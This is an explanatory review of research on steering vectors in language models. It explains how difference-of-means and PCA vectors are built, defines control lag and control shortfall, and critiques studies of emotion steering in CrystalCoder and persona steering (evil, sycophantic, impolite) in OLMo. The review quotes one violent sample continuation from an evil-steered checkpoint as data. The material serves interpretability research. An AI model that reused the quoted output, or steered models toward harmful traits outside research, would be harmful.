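# When a language model can perform a behavior before internal interventions can control it

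## What is the difference between prompting a behavior and controlling it from inside?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Someone who wants a particular behavior from it, such as an angry reply, can ask for it in the input, which is called prompting, or leave the input alone and change the numbers the network computes as it produces the reply. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual hope for the internal method, which is that changing the model's own representations might hold up across contexts better than treating the model as a black box. But a model may produce a behavior when prompted even though changing its internals fails to produce or suppress it, and researchers disagree about how often this happens and why.

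### Tokens, layers and checkpoints

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes layer by layer. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

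Both blocks work by addition. If h is the list of numbers at one token position, a layer replaces it with

h + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, which is why adding something from outside might work. The value of the residual stream at a given layer and position is an activation. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model studied in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers.

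Activations change with every input, while the weights, the parameters that determine what each layer computes, change only when somebody trains or edits the model. Most training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. When they publish these checkpoints, anyone can run the same test on the model at 10%, 50% and 100% of its training.

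### Four things to do with a behavior

Suppose a user has just been rude, and an experimenter is interested in whether the model answers angrily.

A model's prompted capability is how often it shows a behavior, such as anger, when prompted for it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured this for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They had another model score each reply from 0 to 100 and took the share that scored at least 50.

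A probe, by contrast, reads the model's activations without changing its reply. It is a simple classifier trained to tell angry text from calm text, and its accuracy is called the decodability of anger. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random angry example above a random calm one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warned in *Representation Engineering* that what reads a concept well may not control it. Galeone and colleagues later found a direction that detected made-up entities with an AUC of 1.000, but adding it made the model invent more answers about them.

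Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Some writers also use the word for prompting, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for vectors injected into the residual stream. The narrower sense is more useful here because this section compares steering with prompting. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

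In weight editing, the experimenter changes selected parameters without ordinary retraining, and the change persists in every later run of that copy. Much of this work has concerned single facts, though in principle the same method could give a model a bad temper.

### Building a steering vector

The recipe starts from pairs of texts that are alike except for the behavior. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions. One of them asked the model whether it consented to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Each question appeared twice, ending once with the answer letter that showed the behavior and once with the letter that showed its opposite. They ran the model on both versions, recorded the activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer, subtracted, and averaged over many pairs:

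v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ comes from the text with the behavior and h⁻ from its partner. What the two texts share mostly cancels in the subtraction, and the quirks of single pairs shrink in the average. This is the difference of means, the most common way to build a steering vector in language models according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026).

To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h at the chosen layer:

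h ← h + c·v

The coefficient c sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative c pushes the model away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues applied the intervention at every token position after the user's prompt.

A network with only two numbers per activation makes the arithmetic visible. Say that the first number goes with anger and the second with something irrelevant, perhaps sentence length. The experimenter does not know this, and has four pairs:

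| Pair | Calm | Angry | Angry minus calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

The average of the last column is (2, 0), so v = (2, 0). The second number, which is irrelevant, rose in two pairs and fell in two, so its changes cancelled out. Suppose a new prompt produces h = (0.5, 3). With c = 1, the activation becomes (2.5, 3), and its first number is in the range of the angry examples. With c = 4, it becomes (8.5, 3), which is far outside the data, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Real models degrade similarly. Panickssery and colleagues kept their coefficients small because larger ones made the text worse.

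A raw coefficient also means different things in different models, or in one model at different ages, because the typical size of an activation changes during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore used

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of activations at that layer. A coefficient of 0.1 is then a push one tenth as long as a typical activation, at whichever checkpoint.

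The other common vector comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues subtract within pairs as before, scale the differences to equal length, run PCA on them and keep the first component. PCA does not determine the component's sign, so v and −v are equally valid. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by projecting the examples onto v and reversing v if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones.

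On the toy data this procedure can fail completely. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, and here the mean, (2, 0), is the anger direction. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), which vary only in the second number, so the first component is (0, 1). Adding any amount of this component to the new prompt's activation leaves the first number at 0.5. When Zou and colleagues look for what they call functions, such as lying or power-seeking, they flip the sign of every second difference before running PCA. With this change, which would take one line of code, the four differences become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Their mean is zero and they vary most along the first number, so PCA finds the anger direction.

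Something similar happens in real models. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, built vectors in several ways for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used the same contrast pairs and layer throughout and chose the best strength for each vector. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the model picked the intended answer 90% of the time with the difference of means, 80% with a vector made from a classifier's weights, and 64% with the first principal component. On questions about self-awareness, the figures were 80%, 36% and 32%. Im and Li also prove that the difference of means brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than any other single vector. But this result is about activations, and a vector could be the best by that measure and still have little effect on the text.

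The choice of how to compute a steering direction especially complicates the evidence about training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered emotions with first principal components, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered personality traits with differences of means.

### What a failed intervention shows

Someone who had tried only the principal component on Im and Li's self-awareness questions would probably have concluded that the behavior could not be steered. Steerability therefore has to be defined as how far a particular kind of steering changes a behavior while the output stays coherent, with the vector, layer, positions and strength specified. Researchers also measure the change differently. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered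 at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behavior at each strength. They then fitted a straight line to the results and used its slope as the measure of steerability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues subtracted the judge's score without steering from the score with it. These two measures may rank behaviors differently.

The other two quantities also depend on how they are measured. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. A weak prompt lowers prompted capability, just as a weak vector lowers steerability. For example, a model that has only been pretrained may ignore an instruction but convincingly continue a story about a furious character, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote their instructions as third-person character descriptions.

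Failures are therefore harder to interpret than successes. One vector that works shows that the behavior is steerable. When Tan and colleagues found many behaviors that their vectors barely moved, they suggested that the datasets might be too small or too poor, that the model might not represent the behavior as a single direction, or that what people regard as one behavior might be several inside the model. The first explanation concerns the experimenters' data, not the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction corrected no false answers in seven models, at six strengths each. The result is clear for that procedure, but the paper leaves open that a more sophisticated intervention, one not confined to a single layer and position at a fixed strength, could succeed.

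Some intervention must succeed whenever prompting does. If we record every activation while the model answers the angry prompt and copy them all into a run without that prompt, the network will produce the angry reply, since its output depends on nothing else. Galeone and colleagues did a partial version of this for a simple formatting behavior, wrapping data in code markers. They transplanted activations from a run without the markers into a few late layers of a run with them, and the markers disappeared ten times out of ten. Copying a whole run is no use as a control method, because it needs the prompted run to copy from. The dispute is over whether a simple vector, built once and reused on new inputs, can do what the prompt does.

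### Lag and shortfall

That dispute takes two forms, and anger will serve for both.

Control lag is the stretch of training between the point when prompting can first produce a behavior and the point when a steering vector can. It can be measured for anger by testing each checkpoint with an angry prompt and, separately, with an anger vector. She et al. reported such a lag: their anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger earlier. How the vector is built limits what this test can find. Moskvoretskii et al. build theirs from text the model writes when prompted for the trait, so they have no vector to test until prompting works. Their method could therefore show steering starting to work at the same time as prompting or later, but not earlier.

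Control shortfall concerns one fixed model, usually a finished one. Imagine that a prompt raises the anger of the model's replies from 1 to 8 on a ten-point scale, and that the best vector which harms the text no more than the prompt does raises it to 5. The shortfall is 3 points. The condition about harm is essential. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) report that steering Llama 3.1 8B to impersonate public figures scored 51.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 89.1 for prompting, which looks like a large shortfall. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, 90.8 to 87.9. But coherence, averaged over all the behaviors they tried, was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, so it is hard to say how much of that small lead would remain if the steered text had to be as coherent as the prompted text.

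A model can have either gap without the other. Steering might start late and catch up completely by the end of training, or it might pass a modest threshold at the same time as prompting and then level off lower. On a graph of anger against training time, with one curve for prompting and one for steering, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves and the shortfall is the vertical distance. It is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose prompted anger climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over training, and steering always achieves exactly half as much. If a study counts a rating of 4 as success, prompting succeeds at 40% of training and steering at 80%. The study will report a long lag, even though both abilities began to grow at the first step.

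## What did the first study of steering across pretraining find?

Most research on steering uses finished models. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She et al., 2025) followed one model through pretraining to find out when steering starts to work, and describes itself as the first study to do so. The study was posted in August 2025 and published under this title that November, with the same experiments. It is the source of the control lag for anger described above. The effect of the anger vector rose sharply after about 68% of training. The paper reports that the model could express anger earlier, and concludes that expressing an emotion and being steerable toward it are distinct abilities.

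### Preparing the checkpoints

The model was CrystalCoder (Crystal for short), which has 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. It comes from LLM360, a project that publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its training runs. The study used checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights.

A checkpoint that has only been pretrained is hard to test for anger because it tends not to reply to its input. When the researchers typed "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!", the pretrained model continued with an announcement of a New Zealand band's new album. So they first fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogues. The fine-tuned model replied to the insult, though it thanked the user for the compliment. The researchers kept the fine-tuning light so that differences between checkpoints would still come from pretraining. They describe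 it as one pass through a tenth of a dataset of 458 million tokens, but the settings they list, 260 iterations with 4 sequences of 512 tokens, come to only about 530,000 tokens, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the dataset.

For the vectors, ChatGPT-4 wrote 1,500 short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line without apologizing. Each experiment used 256 random pairs of texts. The positive text for anger opened with "Given the anger circumstance", described a scenario and ended with "The intensity of anger is:". The other text in the pair had the same form but used a different emotion and a matching scenario. She and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token in every layer and took the first principal component of the normalized differences between paired activations as that layer's vector.

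They then added these vectors to the top ten layers with a coefficient of 40. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so if the vectors all pointed the same way, the total by the last layer would be ten times a single addition. The paper gives sample replies to the same insult from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned chat version of the final checkpoint, and they vary greatly with the number of layers and the coefficient. At a coefficient of 40, adding a happiness vector to the top five or seven layers left the reply polite and neutral, while adding it to eleven layers produced a gushing reply about being friends forever. With fifteen layers and a coefficient of 60, the reply became incoherent, with phrases like "Share happy and sunny weather!"

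### The ID score

She and colleagues also wanted a way to predict whether steering would work without generating and judging text. They call their framework the Intervention Detector, and its basic quantity is the ID score. If h is the activation that a test text produces in layer l, and v_l is the vector for that layer, the score is the inner product

I_l = h · v_l,

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With v = (1, 0), an activation of (3, 2) scores 3 and an activation of (0, 2) scores 0. A low score, on their reading, means that a linear method like PCA has not captured the concept, so the vector is mostly noise and will probably steer badly.

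They summarize the scores of a checkpoint in two ways. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the layers:

p_l = I_l / (I_1 + … + I_L),  E = −Σ p_l log p_l.

If every layer in a four-layer network scores 0.1, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four layers. If the top layer then rises to 0.9 and the others stay at 0.1, the entropy drops to 0.84. If the second and third layers later reach 0.8 and 0.9, it rises to 1.21. Crystal's entropy followed roughly this course, falling as the upper layers began to score highly and rising slightly as more layers joined them. Steering tended to start working during that late rise, but She and colleagues use entropy only as a sign of the general trend, not to date the change.

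The other summary is the difference between neighboring layers, I_l − I_(l−1). A spike marks a layer where the concept is much easier to detect along the vector than it was one layer earlier. The study compared the checkpoint with the largest spike to the checkpoint where steering became effective.

### When steering began to work

For anger, the ID scores and the steering results changed at about the same time. Before 48% of training, the scores looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, the upper layers scored above 0.8 and the vector began making replies angrier. The checkpoints were 15,000 steps apart, or about seven percentage points of training, so the 68% figure is only precise to within that interval.

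Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly, and She and colleagues call the results for these three inconclusive even at the end of training. The paper puts happiness in neither group.

They ran a second set of experiments on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known and no judge is needed. ARC, in an easy and a challenge version, tests commonsense reasoning, OBQA tests factual knowledge, and RACE tests reading comprehension. Here the paired texts were questions with a correct or an incorrect answer attached. At early checkpoints, adding the resulting vector lowered the model's accuracy. At late ones it raised it:

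| Test | Steering starts to raise accuracy | Largest spike in ID score between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 65% of training | 63% |
| RACE | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy | 98% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |

The two columns agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Both ARC results fall at the end of the run, where any steadily rising quantity reaches its maximum. Only the other two datasets test the spike, and it was not badly wrong on either.

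These experiments also don't measure a control lag in the sense used for anger. The raw checkpoint at 7% already answered 37.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly when the prompt included 25 worked examples, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. So the model had some of the ability long before steering improved it. But making the model more accurate than it normally is is harder than bringing out something it can already do on request, which is all an anger vector has to do. It would not be surprising if steering for accuracy took longer to become possible.

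The early losses in accuracy also show that a coefficient of 40 was strong enough to change the output of early checkpoints, at least on these questions. She and colleagues attribute the losses to noisy vectors. They could have tested this with a random vector of the same length, which should reduce accuracy about as much as a vector that is mostly noise, but they don't report doing so.

### The explanation from linear separability

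A model may be able to express anger and yet not respond to an anger vector. She et al. suggest that this is because steering requires the concept to be linearly separable in the activations as well as present, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the angry examples from the others.

A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Angry texts produce (0, 0) or (1, 1), and calm texts produce (0, 1) or (1, 0). A later layer can tell them apart by checking whether the two numbers are equal, so the model represents anger and can use it. But no straight line separates the two groups, and no single vector turns both calm points into angry ones. Adding (1, 0) moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is angry, but it moves (1, 0) to (2, 0), which neither kind of text produces. The difference between the two groups' means is zero. If training moved all the angry points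 to the right of the calm ones, one vector would work for both calm points.

Research on finished models gives the idea some support. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation between positive and negative activations correlate with steerability in several model families, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists separation along the difference of means among its predictors. She and colleagues also found that early in Crystal's training, the first principal component accounted for no more of the variation than the next few, but it dominated later.

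None of this establishes that anger was present but inseparable in the early checkpoints. The ID score requires only that activations lie along v, which in principle could be true of both angry and calm texts, so it doesn't test separability. A probe tested on new examples would have been more direct, but She and colleagues left probes out because they wanted a method with no extra training. The word "separable" also needs qualifying, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always split 512 activations into any two groups, even random ones. What develops during training can therefore only be a boundary that also works on new texts.

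A more serious problem is that the ID score and the steering experiment use the same vector. If PCA picks a bad direction at an early checkpoint, the score will be low and the steering will fail, even if a good direction exists. We would therefore expect the two measurements to agree whether the model lacks a good direction or PCA failed to find it.

PCA could well have picked bad directions. The toy data in the previous section showed that PCA can discard the difference between angry and calm when it subtracts the mean, and She and colleagues do not describe the sign-flipping step that prevents this. They note that difference-of-means vectors can give similar ID heatmaps, which suggests that PCA was not failing completely, but they leave the comparison of steering results to future work.

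PCA also leaves the sign of the component undetermined, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it. A reversed vector would push the model away from anger, which would look like no effect on a scale of anger and would lower accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. If the sign varied from layer to layer, the ten pushes would partly cancel and the heatmap would look noisy. She and colleagues also found that the vector in layer 28 changed direction abruptly near the checkpoints where steering emerged, and a flipped sign would produce such a change too. They may have handled the sign correctly without mentioning it, but a reader can't check.

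### How early could the model express anger?

She and colleagues report when anger became steerable but not when the model could first express it, so the lag between the two can't be measured from their paper. They state in the caption of their main figure that the model could express anger before it became steerable, and they list among their contributions that steerability is separate from "the ability to express emotion via prompt engineering". But their text includes no prompt that asks for anger, no explanation of how they scored the replies, and no table of prompted anger by checkpoint.

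The length of the lag therefore can't be determined. If prompting worked from the first checkpoint, the lag was about 60 percentage points. If it worked only from 60%, the lag was no longer than the gap between neighboring checkpoints. They also don't specify whether they prompted the raw checkpoints or the fine-tuned ones, which matters a good deal because the raw model answers an insult with music news. Moskvoretskii and colleagues later recorded the missing measurement, a prompted pass rate at each checkpoint.

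She and her colleagues also write that a model can represent anger well before anyone can steer it to express anger. Their measurements of the activations don't show this. The ID scores before 48% looked like noise, as they would if the model had no representation of anger. The claim has to be inferred from behavior, on the grounds that a model that writes angry text on request must represent anger somehow. The missing data on prompting therefore weakens the case for this explanation as well as for the lag itself.

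### The scale that ChatGPT used

ChatGPT scored the steered replies for emotional intensity. Its instructions included CrystalChat's reply when steered toward the same emotion, as the reference for a score of 10. She and colleagues included this reference to make the scores more consistent, and used CrystalChat because they expected the fully fine-tuned model to respond best to steering.

This is a reasonable way to keep a judge from drifting, but it makes the scale relative to the end of training. A checkpoint gets a high score for being as angry as the finished chat model under steering, and that model had much more fine-tuning than any of the checkpoints. The top of the scale is also rather arbitrary. In the paper's printed example, the reply worth 10 is a scolding that ends by telling the user to "fix your own damn code". Elsewhere in the paper, the same chat model with a vector in its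 top seven layers answers the insult with a stream of obscenities. If that reply had been the reference, every checkpoint would presumably have scored lower, and a fixed threshold for success would have put the onset later.

The scale also makes it hard to compare the strengths of different emotions. A 10 for sadness means as sad as CrystalChat became under the sadness vector, and a 10 for anger means as angry as it became under the anger vector, but these may not be equally intense. The order in which the emotions became steerable may still hold despite this problem.

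The most important question for control lag is whether the judge scored prompted and steered replies on the same scale, and the paper doesn't make this clear. If prompting counted as successful as soon as the model sounded angry, while steering had to approach the reference reply, the study would have found a lag even if both abilities had grown together. The instructions to ChatGPT also cover only the intensity of the emotion, so its scores would not show whether a vector had made the text incoherent.

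### One strength for every checkpoint

The researchers tuned the steering coefficient for each model and kept it fixed across that model's checkpoints. Their sample replies at different strengths all come from CrystalChat. If they also used CrystalChat to choose the settings, they chose them where steering worked best. An early checkpoint might have needed a different strength or different layers.

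A fixed raw coefficient is also a problem because activation sizes change during training, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues accounted for by scaling their coefficient. It is unclear which way this biased the result for Crystal. If its activations grew, the push became relatively weaker over time, which makes the late success of steering more striking. But some of that success may come from a relatively stronger push if the activations shrank.

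The paper also reports the number inconsistently. The methods section gives 40 for all experiments, but the limitations section reports that effects were most pronounced at about 10 for Crystal and about 3 for the other model. She and colleagues mention that a difference in activation scale might explain the contrast between the two models, but they did not investigate it.

The fixed strength may also explain why the change was so sudden. In the sample replies, happiness went from invisible to overwhelming between seven and eleven layers, so the final model seems to respond very little until the push passes some threshold, and then strongly. If Crystal became gradually more sensitive to the anger vector throughout training, a vector of fixed strength would still do nothing for a long time and then start to work quite abruptly. A few sample replies are weak evidence for such a threshold, but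 testing each checkpoint at several strengths would have revealed it.

### Vectors that depend on reading comprehension

Each checkpoint's vector came from its own activations, so the vector could be good only if the checkpoint could interpret the paired texts. This is hard for a partly trained model, which has to read a scenario, treat the unfinished sentence about intensity as a question about that scenario, and represent something like the answer in its activation at the final token. She and colleagues acknowledge that the ID score is useful only if the model has reached basic instruction-following ability. Their light fine-tuning was meant to provide that ability, but the model that mistook an insult for a compliment had already been fine-tuned.

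Each text names its emotion just before the end, which gives the model a possible shortcut. A model could produce different activations for the two texts in a pair because one contains the word "anger" and the other the word "sadness", without understanding either scenario. The vector would then partly represent a word. Adding it might still make the model write about anger, but perhaps not in an angry tone. The multiple-choice texts have a similar flaw, since those with correct answers end with a question about truth and those with incorrect answers end with a question about falsehood.

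The 68% mark could therefore be the point in pretraining when a good anger vector could first be extracted from Crystal, and earlier checkpoints might have responded to a good vector if they had been given one. Adding the last checkpoint's vector to earlier checkpoints would test this. The study compared the directions of vectors from different checkpoints but reports no experiment that steered one checkpoint with another's vector. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, describes a related test on OLMo, an open family of models. Vectors from late pretraining checkpoints had modest effects on a chat model, and vectors from checkpoints after further training had much larger effects on the same chat model, so the difference must have come from the vectors.

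### What 68% of training refers to

Crystal had an unusual pretraining process with three phases (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *CRYSTAL*). The first used 345 billion tokens, about 95% of them natural language. The second used 927 billion tokens, and 63% of the data was code. The third used 100 billion tokens, mostly Python and web code.

The percentages She and colleagues give seem to cover only the second phase of training. That phase lasted 214,387 steps, so 15,000 steps is 7.00% of it and 150,000 steps is 69.97%, exactly the figures in their table of accuracies. If so, the first checkpoint they tested had already seen about 410 billion tokens, and the study contains no observations from the first quarter or so of training. The anger vector began to work after roughly 975 billion tokens, which is 77% of the first two phases together. More importantly, the early part of their graph shows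 a model that had already been trained substantially and whose training data had just changed.

The change temporarily hurt the model's performance. Tao and colleagues report that its score on HellaSwag, a test in which it picks the most plausible continuation of a text, dropped from about 71 to 67 within the first thousand steps of the second phase. The score took about 70% of the phase to recover, and the anger vector started to work at almost exactly the same point.

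The ARC-Challenge scores in the study by She and colleagues follow a similar pattern. The raw checkpoints scored between 41% and 43% from about 28% to 70% of the way through the second phase, then rose to 45.8% at the next checkpoint. Tao and colleagues report 42.8% at the end of the first phase, so the model made no real progress on this test for most of the second. This is some evidence against the claim that steerability is separate from reasoning ability, because both improved at about the same time.

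Crystal may therefore have become steerable toward anger when its general command of language recovered from the switch to code. It might even have been steerable at the end of the first phase and then lost this, but the series starts too late to show it. The coincidence in timing doesn't prove either explanation, and a general recovery would not by itself explain why sadness came later than anger. She and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower to see whether the training schedule caused the rise in ID scores on the multiple-choice tests. But every version started from the same checkpoints, so this could not test the effect of the earlier change of data. Ruling that out would require a model whose data mixture stayed constant.

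She and colleagues also studied Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that, like Crystal, was released by LLM360. They computed emotion ID scores at every 10% of its pretraining and found heatmaps like Crystal's, which they take as evidence that their observations hold across model families. The heatmaps show that anger vectors came to line up with the activations in both models, but not when steering began to work in Amber. The coefficient of about 3 implies that they steered Amber, but they report no anger scores for it by checkpoint, under either steering or prompting, so the evidence for the lag comes from a single training run.

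## Why did a later study find control almost from the start of pretraining?

In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. They traced steering vectors through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and found vectors that worked after 12.6 billion tokens, which they give as 0.22% of the run. Crystal's anger vector needed about 975 billion tokens, so the results conflict in tokens as well as in percentages. The earliest Crystal checkpoint that She and colleagues tested had already been trained on about 410 billion tokens, more than thirty times as many as OLMo needed.

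### How the study built its vectors

The study used 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Ten come from the first 2% of the run, where the researchers expected the most change. They chose four traits, which they call personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

Their method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which used instructions to make chat models show a trait. For raw checkpoints, the researchers replaced the instructions with a description of a man called Alex. In one version he intends to cause harm, and in another he has a strong ethical compass. They followed the description with an unfinished sentence for the checkpoint to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five pairs of descriptions and 20 sentences gave 100 continuations for each side of a trait.

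GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored every continuation from 0 to 100, once for the intended trait and once for coherence. The researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the tokens the checkpoint had written and subtracted the average for good Alex from the average for evil Alex.

The filter matters most at early checkpoints. Suppose only 10 of 100 continuations written for evil Alex are evil, and those ten differ from the harmless ones by 2 units along some direction. Averaging all 100 shrinks the difference to 0.2. Keeping only the ten preserves the full 2 units, but their average is about three times noisier than an average over 100. Since the signal is ten times larger, the filtered vector still has about three times the signal-to-noise ratio.

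To test a vector, they added it at one layer while the checkpoint continued 20 new sentences about Alex, ten times each, with no description of his character. They used layer 16 of 32 for three traits and layer 20 for humor.

### When each trait became steerable

The table shows how much steering changed the trait score (out of 100) at some of the checkpoints. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

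| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | no vector | no vector | no vector | no vector |
| 8.4 billion | no vector | no vector | no vector | no vector |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | no vector |
| 21.0 billion | +8.7* | +8.8* | +13.6 | +1.2* |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 126 billion | +10.0 | +12.9 | +25.0 | +2.4* |
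| 1.25 trillion | +16.6 | +22.1 | +31.5 | +2.1* |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that the effect for evil saturates by about 12 billion tokens. In their data this happens a little later, since the effect doubles between 12.6 and 29.4 billion tokens and then varies between 10 and 20 points for the rest of training. The onset for sycophancy is also less sharp than in the headline figure, because its vector failed the significance test at four of the seven checkpoints between 12.6 and 84 billion tokens and passed at every checkpoint only from 126 billion. Even if sycophancy is counted as steerable only from that point, three of the four traits were steerable after about 2% of pretraining.

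Humor is the exception. Its vector had small, scattered effects for half the run and did not pass the test consistently until 2.97 trillion tokens. The researchers suggest that humor requires an understanding of context that the model was still developing, while evil is simple and common online.

These effects are modest on average, but they probably vary widely between continuations. In a separate experiment on the final pretraining checkpoint, the evil vector raised scores by an average of 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. If one continuation in eight scored 90 and the rest scored 0, the average would be about 11 and the standard deviation about 30. So the vector probably made a minority of continuations thoroughly evil and left most unaffected. One such evil continuation came from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, which continued a sentence about business competitors with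 "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The judge scored it 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

To test whether any intervention of that size would have the same effect, the researchers tried random directions and vectors built from the same continuations with the labels shuffled. They matched the layer and strength and repeated each control three times at five checkpoints. The effects of both kinds of control stayed near zero, and those of the real vectors were three to ten times as large. This is good evidence that the early vectors carry something specific to the trait. The Crystal study lacks such a control.

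### Weak prompting, strong steering

The prompted pass rate generally rose during pretraining, but steering strength didn't rise with it. Vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

An early checkpoint that seldom wrote an evil Alex on request responded to the evil vector about as well as the finished model did. This is less surprising given that the filter discards failures, so a low pass rate leaves fewer examples but doesn't make the remaining ones worse. The result still fits poorly with the idea that control comes late.

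The finished model shows a different gap, between the evil scores reached by prompting and by steering. In a comparison of prompt formats for evil, 72% of the pairs written with character descriptions passed the filters. Each passing evil continuation had scored above 50, so the average prompted score must have been at least 36. With steering, the average on the same style of prompt was about 13. The two figures come from different sentences, and the researchers did not match the side effects of the two methods, but the difference is too large to dismiss. On these numbers, OLMo has almost no control lag for evil but possibly a large control shortfall.

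### What this design cannot detect

After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo wrote coherent text about evil Alex, but he did nothing evil in it. A good vector might already have worked at that point, but the researchers had none to test because they build vectors only from output where prompting succeeded. They acknowledge this and call their onset estimates conservative.

The results for evil do put an upper limit on the lag between prompting and steering. Prompting failed at 8.4 billion tokens, and both prompting and steering succeeded at 12.6 billion. If both abilities lasted once they appeared, the lag was at most 4.2 billion tokens, or 0.07% of training. The lag looks more real for humor, because some prompted continuations passed the filters at 21 billion tokens and steering was unreliable for a long time afterward. But the steering push was weaker for humor, at 0.3 of the typical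 activation length instead of 0.5, and a handful of passing continuations is a very low bar for saying that prompting worked.

Researchers could avoid this problem by taking the vector from another source, such as a late checkpoint or activations recorded while the early checkpoint processes evil text that it didn't generate. The study only tested transfer from early checkpoints to later models, not the reverse.

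### Do the early vectors still work in the finished model?

The earliest vectors point in quite a different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding an early vector of length 1 moves the activation 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine very close to 0, so 0.3 is a real but loose resemblance.

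Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the early vectors to the fully post-trained chat model and concluded that they still steer it. The sycophancy results support this, since the vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the vector from the end of pretraining. For evil, the earliest vector raised the score by only 0.09 points out of 100, compared with 11.3 for the final pretraining vector. The 0.09-point increase is statistically significant because the chat model otherwise almost never scores above zero, but nobody reading the output would notice it.

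The onset of control over impoliteness depends on which model receives the vectors. A vector from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, 0.2% of the way through pretraining, made that checkpoint ruder by 16.9 points. In the chat model, the first impoliteness vector to have a significant effect came from 2.97 trillion tokens, about 49% of the way through.

Some of this is resistance that the chat model acquired after pretraining. The study also tested an intermediate version, trained on example dialogues but not yet put through preference training, where a model learns to favor the better of two replies. The evil vector from 29.4 billion tokens added 11.9 points in that version, compared with 1.4 in the final chat model.

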